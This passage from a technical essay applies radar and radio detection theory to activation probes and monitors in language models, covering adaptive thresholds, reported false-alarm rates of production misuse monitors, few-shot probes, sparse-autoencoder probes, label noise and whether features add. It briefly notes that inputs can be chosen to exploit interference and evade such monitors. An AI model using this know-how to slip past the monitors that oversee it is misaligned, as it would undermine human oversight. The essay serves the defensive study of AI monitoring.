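The averages miss almost every attack, and the token-level maximum raises an alarm on nearly half of the ordinary prompts, much as the calculation predicts. Averaging over ten tokens and then taking the maximum is a compromise that works well here. Training on long prompts worked about equally well but cost 22 times as much. The attention probes also pass each activation vector through a small neural network, so the rows differ in more than their aggregation method.

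### Letting the threshold follow the interference

A fixed threshold's false-alarm rate varies from text to text, because the number of active concepts varies. Radar has the same problem when rain or a rough sea raises the background level. Constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) methods solve it by estimating the background near the point being tested. The usual version averages the power received from slightly nearer and farther distances, skips the distances immediately next to the tested one in case the echo spills into them, and sets the threshold at a fixed multiple of that average.

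The length of an activation vector can serve the same purpose as the nearer and farther cells in radar. With random directions, |h|² is about the sum of the squared strengths of the active concepts, so the interference has a standard deviation of about |h|/√n. Dividing the matched filter's score by this standard deviation gives √n times the cosine of the angle between a_i and h. A threshold on the cosine similarity is therefore a simple CFAR detector. In 4,096 dimensions, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to a cosine threshold of 0.048.

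The table compares this detector with a fixed threshold that gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1% when 50 concepts are active. The monitored concept has strength 0.5.

| Other active concepts, k | False alarms, fixed | Hits, fixed | False alarms, CFAR | Hits, CFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0006% | 98% | 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 92% | 0.1% | 92% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 84% | 0.1% | 54% |
| 200 | 6.1% | 76% | 0.1% | 20% |

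With the fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate rises by a factor of 10,000 from the sparsest texts to the densest. With CFAR, it stays constant and the hit rate drops instead. Interference reduces the separation equally in both cases, but a constant number of alarms is easier to plan for when an operator reviews them by hand. A constant rate is not always the best use of a limited number of false alarms. Allowing more of them on sparse texts and fewer on dense ones, or the reverse, may catch more cases overall.

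A probe that reads activation vectors after the model has rescaled them to a fixed length gets this correction for free.

The length of h is a poor guide to the interference in the score if the interference is uneven across directions. One very strong concept at right angles to a_i makes h longer without affecting the score, so the threshold rises and the monitor can miss its concept. Radar engineers have a similar problem when a second aircraft sits among the reference cells. Some of their methods use a middle-ranked cell, which a single strong echo can't shift much, instead of the average. For a network, one could apply a set of decoy readouts for concepts known to be absent and use the median of their absolute scores. Another remedy is to whiten the activations and then take the cosine, which radar engineers call the adaptive coherence estimator. Estimating the background from few references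 raises the threshold needed for a given false-alarm rate. With 16 Gaussian decoys and an ordinary average of their squared scores, the threshold for a 0.1% rate rises from 3.1 to 3.7 estimated standard deviations.

### Monitors in production

Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, report false-alarm and miss rates on test data for several kinds of prompt. Together, these rates imply a d-prime if the scores are roughly Gaussian. The table gives d-primes calculated this way for the rolling-window probe they selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same texts.

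| Attacks | Harmless prompts | Selected probe: false alarms, misses | d-prime | Gemini 2.5 Flash: false alarms, misses | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Ordinary coding requests | 0.7%, 8.6% | 3.8 | 0.3%, 8.6% | 4.1 |
| Short | Harmless security questions | 6.7%, 8.6% | 2.9 | 14.1%, 8.6% | 2.4 |
| Multi-turn | Harmless security conversations | 11.5%, 26.3% | 1.8 | 19.7%, 13.5% | 2.0 |

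Questions about how a past data breach worked share most of their concepts with attacks, so interference would show up in the second and third rows. The probe does worse there, but so does Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can use all of its computation to read the prompt. Much of the difficulty therefore probably comes from the task itself, since defence and attack are hard to tell apart, rather than from the probe's readout.

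Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates, in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as the miss rate. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, then under the Bayes rule for thresholds, these weights make a single miss count about 1,000 times as much as a single false alarm. At that base rate, only 1.3% of the probe's alarms on short prompts would be right.

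That is acceptable if an alarm leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. In a cascade, the probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, at about one-fiftieth the cost of running Flash on everything. The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

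*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor used at Anthropic that appends a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess whether the conversation is harmful. This monitor isn't a probe, but it performs at a similar level. On Claude Fable 5, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. For Gaussian scores, those rates would correspond to d-prime values of 3.1 and 3.9. Because the stronger classifier is the reference, harmful conversations that both miss do not count as errors.

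Other monitors read activations but have no concept fixed in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey considers such monitors more urgent now because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

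Someone who wants to evade or trigger a monitor can also choose inputs that exploit interference. Shi and colleagues list adversarial vulnerability among the phenomena that researchers have tried to explain with superposition.

### Training on a handful of examples

Rare concepts are hard to learn as well as to monitor, because a researcher may have only a few real examples. Suppose the noise is white in 4,096 dimensions, the best possible d-prime is 4, and a mean-difference probe has five positive examples and unlimited negatives. In theory, the sampling error in the positive mean is then much larger than the signal, and the probe reaches a d-prime of only 0.55 and an AUROC of 0.65. If the noise occupied only 50 dimensions, the same five examples would give a d-prime of 3.1 and an AUROC of 0.99.

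Real activations seem closer to the favourable case, at least for some concepts. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers from those of Llama-3.3-70B. They compared balanced training sets with sets that kept all available negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They tested 13 kinds of probe, and the table averages the gain from the extra negatives over the five best.

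| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1 to 10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| Honesty | 1 to 10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50 to 150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

Extra negatives can help by removing the sampling error in the negative mean, which is half of the total error in a balanced set. They can also be used to estimate the covariance of the interference, which measures how much each direction varies when the concept is absent. This estimate needs no positives, but it makes the probe more specific to one kind of text. On a set of spam text messages, adding negatives to probes trained with up to ten positives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the detection rate by 3.1 percentage points at the same false-alarm rate. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures were slightly worse.

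Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more positive examples based on the real ones. Doubling the set this way raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.026 and the hit rate by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Generating 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they began to detect the style of the generated texts. The generated examples also share whatever other concepts appear in the few originals, so adding them cannot average those concepts out of the mean difference.

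"Reliable" in the title refers to tests with equal numbers of positives and negatives. If only one text in 10,000 is positive, at most 1% of the alarms from a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate are correct, even if the probe catches every positive. Spam is also an easy concept for a language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim point out, and a subtle form of misalignment might have a much weaker signal.

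### SAE latents as detectors

In principle, an SAE should help most when labels are scarce, because it has already learned a set of readouts from unlabelled text and a researcher only has to pick the right ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma-2-9B, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with logistic regression and four other standard classifiers on the raw activations.

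Comparing the best of many SAE probes with one baseline would favour the SAEs, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the results on test data. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Including them brought no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples or when one class made up only 5% of the data. Where up to half of the training labels were wrong, they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again had no advantage.

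A possible reason, from detection theory, is that the latents are computed from the activation vector, so they can't contain more information about the concept than it does. The encoder's thresholds also set weak readings to zero, so a concept at strength 0.2 may not activate its own latent at all. This fits two other results from the same paper, in which probes improved when they used more latents and when they used SAEs with more latents active on each text.

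An earlier Anthropic report had found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest value over the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this effect. On 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the baseline 2.2% of the time when they read only the last token and 19.6% of the time when they took the maximum over all tokens. But the baseline still read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baseline an attention probe that could use the whole text, the SAE probes won 8.7% of the time, so most of their apparent advantage came from aggregating over tokens.

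These SAEs date from 2024. In a comparison of eight SAE designs on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, newer designs tended to do slightly better, but the trend was not significant. In 2026, Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found no advantage for a TopK SAE over the raw activations. SAEs do make it easier to find out what a probe relies on, because many latents already have descriptions.

### Texts that contain no evidence

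A poor score may also mean that most of the test texts are unrelated to the concept. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) worked out how much this matters for social bias probes, which predict which of two groups, such as men or women, a sentence is about. Every sentence in the standard test mentions a group. Hai and Li instead had only a share α of the sentences mention one, which they call the purity, and gave the remaining neutral sentences random labels.

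Suppose the two groups are Gaussian with the same covariance and a d-prime of d, and neutral sentences lie halfway between them. To find the AUROC, compare a random sentence from each group. Both mention their group with probability α², and the gap between their means is then d. Exactly one does with probability 2α(1 − α), and the gap is d/2. Otherwise the comparison is a coin toss. The best possible AUROC is therefore

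α² Φ(d/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(d/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

and no nonlinear probe can exceed it either. For very large d, it approaches ½ + α(2 − α)/2. With a purity of 0.3, even flawless detection of every mention gives an AUROC of only 0.755.

Hai and Li tested this on six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B, and on gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence mentioned a group, all 24 combinations of model and attribute had an AUROC of 1.000. At a purity of 0.3 with 300 sentences, the same models scored 0.67 to 0.73. The formula used a d-prime measured only on the pure set and predicted the scores at nine levels of purity with a typical error of 0.015. The largest average error for any combination was 0.048, mostly because real probes fell short of the optimum.

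A monitor for a single concept will miss many positives if many of the texts labeled positive contain no trace of the concept. For example, if the label "written by a scammer" applies to whole conversations and only 30% of the messages contain anything suspicious, the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate can't go much above 30%, even with a better readout.

A perfect AUROC can also hide problems. In the pure set, the AUROC was 1.000 throughout, although d-prime ranged from 8 to 40. When a language model rephrased the template sentences more naturally, the d-prime for gender in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.3 to 2.8, while the AUROC fell only to 0.984. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor went from catching practically everything to catching 39%.

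### Telling the causes of failure apart

Superposition, wrong labels, a change in the kind of text, and a missing signal can all give a monitor the same low score, so the score alone doesn't identify the cause. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Add or remove an accompanying concept and leave the monitored one alone | The score shifts although the correct answer does not |
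| Wrong labels | Ask people to relabel the monitor's apparent errors without seeing its scores | The new labels often agree with the monitor |
| Shift | Train a fresh probe on the new kind of text | The fresh probe works and the old one doesn't |
| Missing signal | Train fresh linear and nonlinear probes at several layers, with enough data | All of them stay at chance |

Kantamneni and colleagues found wrong labels in CoLA, a widely used set of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE latent that responded to ungrammatical text had an AUROC of 0.76, but many of its apparent false alarms were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. If 25% of the labels in each class were wrong at random, a perfect detector would score only 0.75, because a share η of wrong labels multiplies the AUROC's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2η. The latent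 was not perfect, since it matched the corrected labels only about as often as the original labels did. But on the mislabelled sentences it did considerably better than logistic regression, which had been trained on the wrong labels. Logistic regression could also flag suspicious labels, so finding them didn't require an SAE.

A monitor can also fail when its inputs shift. A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations. Its readout detected the English words rather than the idea, so the drop occurred because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all, rather than because of interference, which could have had a similar effect.

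A correlation in the training data can look like interference, because in both cases an accompanying concept changes the score. Retraining with that concept balanced across the two classes distinguishes them, because it removes only the correlation's effect. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 by responding to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, a flaw in the dataset that analyzing feature directions would not have fixed. Hai and Li deliberately created a correlation between gender and whether a sentence was about a profession or a personality trait. On balanced test sentences, the AUROC fell from 0.699 without the correlation to 0.615 with a strong one. They saw no effect when every sentence mentioned gender, because the scores were then at their ceiling.

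If interference still seems the most likely cause, subtraction is a more direct test. The researcher estimates the direction and strength of the accompanying concept, subtracts its contribution from h and applies the same readout again. If the missed cases now score above the threshold, interference caused the misses. Like interference cancellation, and for the same reason, this test works only if the estimated direction is fairly accurate.

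Showing that a signal is missing takes the most data, because a small test can miss a real one. With K test texts, half of them from each class, an uninformative probe's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3K). That is 0.058 for 100 texts, so a result of 0.55 doesn't establish whether a signal is present. Hai and Li use this spread to calculate that an optimal readout with a d-prime of 1.8 and a purity of 10% needs about 940 test texts for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. A trained probe needs more. In their simulations, probes became likely to detect a signal only at about twice the purity that the theory requires.

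Two common shortcuts make these tests too optimistic. The first is to treat random splits of the same data as independent experiments. When Hai and Li applied their own procedure to pure noise, doing this with five splits gave a "significant" result 22% to 37% of the time, instead of 5%. The second is to estimate d-prime on the same examples used to estimate the mean and covariance. With 300 examples in 768 dimensions and no signal, this gave an estimate of 3.24. Using separate halves of the data for the two mean differences reduced it to 0.50.

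A researcher can also check whether the model has the information by prompting it for the answer. Tyagi and Heimersheim used only emails that Gemma-2-9B classified correctly when prompted, and only dishonest answers to questions that Llama had answered correctly under neutral conditions. If a probe fails on such cases, the fault more likely lies with the readout, the layer or the training data, because the model can work out the answer. A wrong answer from the model doesn't show that the information is missing, because a model may represent a concept that it cannot or will not report.

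## Where does the comparison with radio communications fail?

Radio engineers could trust their equation because they had designed the system it describes. They assigned the signatures, each phone sent data unrelated to the others', and the signals added up in the air. None of these conditions is guaranteed in a neural network. Some of the detection results still hold, but others depend on one of these conditions.

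### Feature directions have to be estimated

A base station starts with a list of signatures, but an interpretability researcher starts with activation vectors. The feature directions may not be identifiable from these vectors, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine them. Some ambiguities don't matter, such as the order of the concepts or whether a direction is made longer and its strengths proportionally smaller, but others are more serious.

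Suppose two concepts have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their strengths are independent and Gaussian with equal variance. The activation vectors form a round cloud, and the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) fit it as well as the original two, however much data there is. If each concept is instead active on only 1% of inputs, nearly all the nonzero vectors lie on two lines through the origin, and those lines are the feature directions. Sparsity also helps when there are more concepts than dimensions, since three concepts in a plane produce three lines. But if two concepts always occur together in the same proportion, only a fixed combination of their directions appears in the data.

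Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, split the problem into two steps. The first rests on a theorem that Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024 for networks that classify their inputs. It assumes that:

- a set of underlying variables on a sphere generates the inputs, in clusters;
- a linear classifier reads the layer in question, and training reaches the lowest possible loss;
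- the layer has exactly as many dimensions as there are underlying variables.

The activations are then a linear function of the underlying variables, as the additive model requires. The theorem doesn't determine which linear function, so the directions remain unknown. It also excludes superposition, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, because superposition needs more concepts than dimensions. It covers only the layer that feeds the classifier, whereas monitors often read a middle layer.

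The second step uses sparse coding to find the directions, relying on sparsity as in the example above. In theory this can recover the directions up to order and scale, but SAEs do not always find the same features in different models. Klindt and colleagues suggest that imperfect sparse coding may be the reason.

Several earlier results hold even when the directions are unknown. The rank limit, the Welch bound and the minimum widths of Garg and colleagues apply to every possible set of directions. A linear probe learns its readout from labels, as Madhow and Honig's receiver learns its own from a training sequence. The decorrelator and interference cancellation do need the other concepts' directions, so the quality of the dictionary that supplies those directions limits how well both methods work.

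### Concepts occur together

Concepts in a text are correlated, unlike the bits that different phones send. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues examine how a network stores correlated concepts. They trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on word occurrences in Wikipedia, using 10,000 common words as the concepts. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, so the words had realistic correlations and each word's true strength was either 0 or 1.

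The simplest case of helpful interference is two words that always appear together with equal strength and share a single dimension, with a_1 = a_2 = 0.71. The matched filter for the first word gives 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2, which equals x_1, so half of the correct reading is interference. More generally, if all M strengths vary along only n independent directions, an autoencoder without a ReLU can reconstruct them perfectly. The interference in readout i is then (1 − |a_i|²)x_i, where each strength is measured from its average, so the interference is proportional to the signal.

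The trained networks used this effect. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", but a passage naming all twelve months did not, because their contributions nearly cancelled. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, whereas the best linear decoder would reach 0.1 for ten uncorrelated, equally frequent concepts per dimension with evenly spread directions. The months' high frequency probably also helped. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

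Networks relied more on helpful interference when the layer was narrow or when training included weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Giving every concept a direction of length 1 takes a total squared length of M, while the arrangement that exploits correlations takes only n, so its penalty is smaller. Language models are often trained with weight decay, which may be one reason they represent related concepts with similar directions.

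Whether this overlap helps a monitor seems to depend on the texts. Prieto and colleagues found that their network reconstructed the word "Beatles" with an R² above 0.5 in real passages, but close to zero when it was the only word in the input. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. A monitor built on this readout would work well on ordinary articles about the band but miss an isolated mention in an unrelated text.

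An invented example shows which readouts still work when features are correlated. Let the directions for "Christmas" and "December" have an overlap of 0.6, and let both features appear with strength 1 in half of the texts and neither in the other half. The noise has a variance of 0.0625 in every direction, and C is the covariance of the activation vectors.

| Readout for "Christmas" | d-prime on these texts | Response to "December" relative to "Christmas" |
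|---|---|---|
| Matched filter, a_1 | 6.4 | 0.6 |
| Decorrelator | 3.2 | 0 |
| C⁻¹a_1 | 1.0 | −0.55 |
| Trained linear probe, a_1 + a_2 | 7.2 | 1 |

The decorrelator discards the evidence from "December" and has half the matched filter's d-prime, but it is the only one of the four that "December" alone cannot affect. The trained probe performs best on these texts but cannot distinguish the two concepts.

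The readout C⁻¹a_1, which is the best linear readout when concepts are independent, is the worst here because its negative response to a_2 cancels much of the signal. Whitening also cancelled signal earlier, when the direction was misjudged, but here a_1 is exact. When concepts are correlated, the best linear readout of concept i is C⁻¹ times the sum over all j of cov(x_i, x_j)a_j. Least-squares regression on labels finds this readout without needing any of these terms separately.

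On the opposing view, overlap is noise to filter out. A 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes "interference weights", unwanted connections between features that superposition creates, as "essentially noise" that makes the model's predictions worse or at least does not improve them.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) reports evidence for this from a trained one-layer transformer. The model's parts communicate through a 256-entry activation vector. The strength of a connection between two parts is the inner product of the direction one writes and the direction the other reads, much like the responses w_i·a_j. When the model is partway through the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions" as the next token. That token never follows "IN" in the training data,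 so the connection can only do harm.

Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the model's output raised its loss (a measure of prediction error) by only 0.01 nats. But helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, and there were still more helpful ones than the model has parameters. The size of an overlap therefore doesn't show whether it is useful, and a rule that removes every large overlap would remove some useful ones. Both views can be right about different pairs of concepts.

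### Activations may not add

Radio signals add because of the physics of the air, but whether a network's representations add has to be tested. Klindt and colleagues gave an image model a picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both, then compared the sum of the first two activation vectors with the third. They repeated the test with photographs of a dog and a cat. Over ten such examples, the sum resembled the combined picture's vector significantly more than the two single pictures' vectors resembled each other. The same test on the raw pixels showed no such effect. This supports approximate addition for simple scenes, though ten examples can't show how large the difference between the sum and the combined picture's vector is.

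Pure addition also loses track of which concepts belong together. "A blue triangle and a red square" contains the same four concepts as "a blue square and a red triangle". If the layer only added their directions, both scenes would have the same activation vector and no detector could tell them apart. Klindt and colleagues list this "binding problem" among the open questions. A network that distinguishes the scenes must represent something more, perhaps with separate directions for combinations such as "blue triangle".

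Some concepts occupy more than one dimension. In 2025 Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a monitor for Monday uses Monday's direction. Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero. A threshold of 0.8 works, but Monday scores only 0.38 higher than Tuesday or Sunday, while it scores 1 higher than an input with no day. The d-prime for distinguishing Monday from Tuesday or Sunday is therefore 62% lower than the d-prime for distinguishing Monday from no day.

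Detecting whether a text mentions any day is harder. The seven vectors average to zero, and any line through the centre has at most four of them on one side, so no linear readout in this plane has an AUROC above 4/7, or 0.57. A nonlinear detector can measure the distance from the centre. When a signal's phase is unknown, radio receivers do this by squaring and adding the outputs of two matched filters. A linear probe would work if the network also added a direction common to all seven days.

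Claflin (2026) disputes additivity more directly in *Feature Integration Spaces*, arguing that activations encode how concepts combine as well as which ones are present, so "surprise" with "birthday" adds something different from "surprise" with "diagnosis". Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from its latents. The second model, which had linear terms and terms for products of latents, reduced the error by 23%.

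The linear terms contributed 95.5% of that improvement. Adding a linear function of the latents only changes the decoder's directions, so this part of the gain is compatible with the additive model. When Claflin trained both models together, the corrections reduced the SAE's distortion of the language model's predictions by 51.9%, but the linear terms alone reduced it by 50.9%. An intervention on one combination feature produced a non-additive effect on the model's word choices (p = 0.027), but Claflin had picked that feature from 7,500 for its sensitivity. Concepts may still interact, but in this language model the interactions look like a small correction to a mostly additive representation.

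A network's response to vectors can also fail to be additive. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths, and found two vectors that each steered toward one behaviour but whose sum steered toward an unrelated third. Training searched for vectors with these properties, so they may not resemble anything that ordinary text produces. Hewitt replies that mean differences and SAE directions have no better claim to being natural. The experiments are a strong warning about steering but weaker evidence about monitoring, which depends on the activations that real inputs cause, not on how later layers react to an artificially added vector.

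Much of the detection theory does not assume additivity. The Neyman-Pearson lemma holds for any two known distributions, and Fisher's discriminant needs only the class means and the covariance. The limits on how many concepts a layer can hold do assume additivity. Interference cancellation does too, because it has to subtract one concept without changing the rest.

### How much interference do real networks have?

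According to several studies from late 2026, networks are much tidier than the theory of superposition suggests. These studies use "neuron" in a narrower sense than an entry of h. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which reads the activation vector and computes a long list of numbers, each the activation of one neuron. The block multiplies each activation by a fixed vector belonging to that neuron and adds the results to h, so a neuron's fixed vector is a direction in the sense of the additive model.

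Neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and superposition became the standard explanation. Cammarata rejects it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary, and Cammarata stresses that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. Many apparent mixtures seem to result from gradual growth. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

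In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to both a password-cracking tool and the Gospels, but in both cases it contributes the name "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE latents do.

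But none of this measures how much feature directions overlap. Suppose three neurons write the French, dog and music directions to the two-dimensional layer described at the beginning, and each responds only to its own concept. A text full of references to dogs still scores higher than a French text on the matched filter for French. Neurons can also respond to several concepts when the feature directions don't overlap, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular directions rotated by 45 degrees. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists such a rotation among the ways this can happen without superposition.

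Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, combines the two findings. Linsefors expects compression in the activation vector, where it is needed much more, but not among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise.

The number of active neurons supports the first half of this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations from the expert blocks of a Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted the neurons that 23 models needed to stay within the same rise. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 on each token, and the smallest about 14,000. These neurons all add their outputs to an activation vector with at most a few thousand entries, so even a decoder given a list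 of the active neurons could not recover all their activations from that vector. There may be fewer active concepts than active neurons, since many neurons may contribute to one concept, as they seem to when a model recalls a fact.

In the most direct measurement so far, on the tiny transformer, most of the unwanted connections had little effect on the model's predictions. One reason is that other parts of the model outweigh them, as they did with "utions". Another, which Anthropic's researchers observed in the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, is that many connected pairs of features are never active together in millions of tokens. Only the second reason helps a monitor, because an external probe has no other parts to outweigh its errors, so interference that has little effect on the model can still make the probe unreliable.

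Designers can build a monitor before this debate is settled, because the spread of a probe's scores on texts without the concept already includes whatever interference those texts cause. A neuron with a clear meaning is also not necessarily a good detector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen for their meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

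### A readable concept may be unused

A phone transmits data so that a receiver can recover it, but a network doesn't encode most of what a probe can read for that purpose. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature, from the claim that it is present in the activations up to the claim that it plays a role in the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale. Supporting a claim near the top requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

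A probe can score well even when the network has no direction for the concept. In the earlier example, concept B appeared in 80% of the texts with A and 20% of the others. If a layer represented only B, a probe trained to detect A would detect B instead and still reach an AUROC of 0.80. Its AUROC would fall to 0.5 on test texts where B was equally common with and without A.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tests whether a small network uses the information that a probe can read from it. The network learned to output where one American city lies relative to another. A linear probe read the cities' coordinates from the network's internal vectors with an R² of 0.98, including for cities left out of the probe's training. This shows that the coordinates are readable, but not that the network uses them. Prieto and colleagues then kept the dimensions that encode the coordinates and replaced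 the rest, over 90% of the total, with their averages. The network's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates instead, accuracy fell to 22%, so the network does use them.

A monitor can work without passing such a test, since it needs only a reliable association between the score and the concept. The test matters when someone wants to explain why a model acted as it did, or to change its behaviour by removing a concept. It may also matter for how long a monitor stays reliable. If the network doesn't use a concept, further training can erase or move its direction without making the model's predictions worse, so the probe needs to be rechecked after every update to the model.
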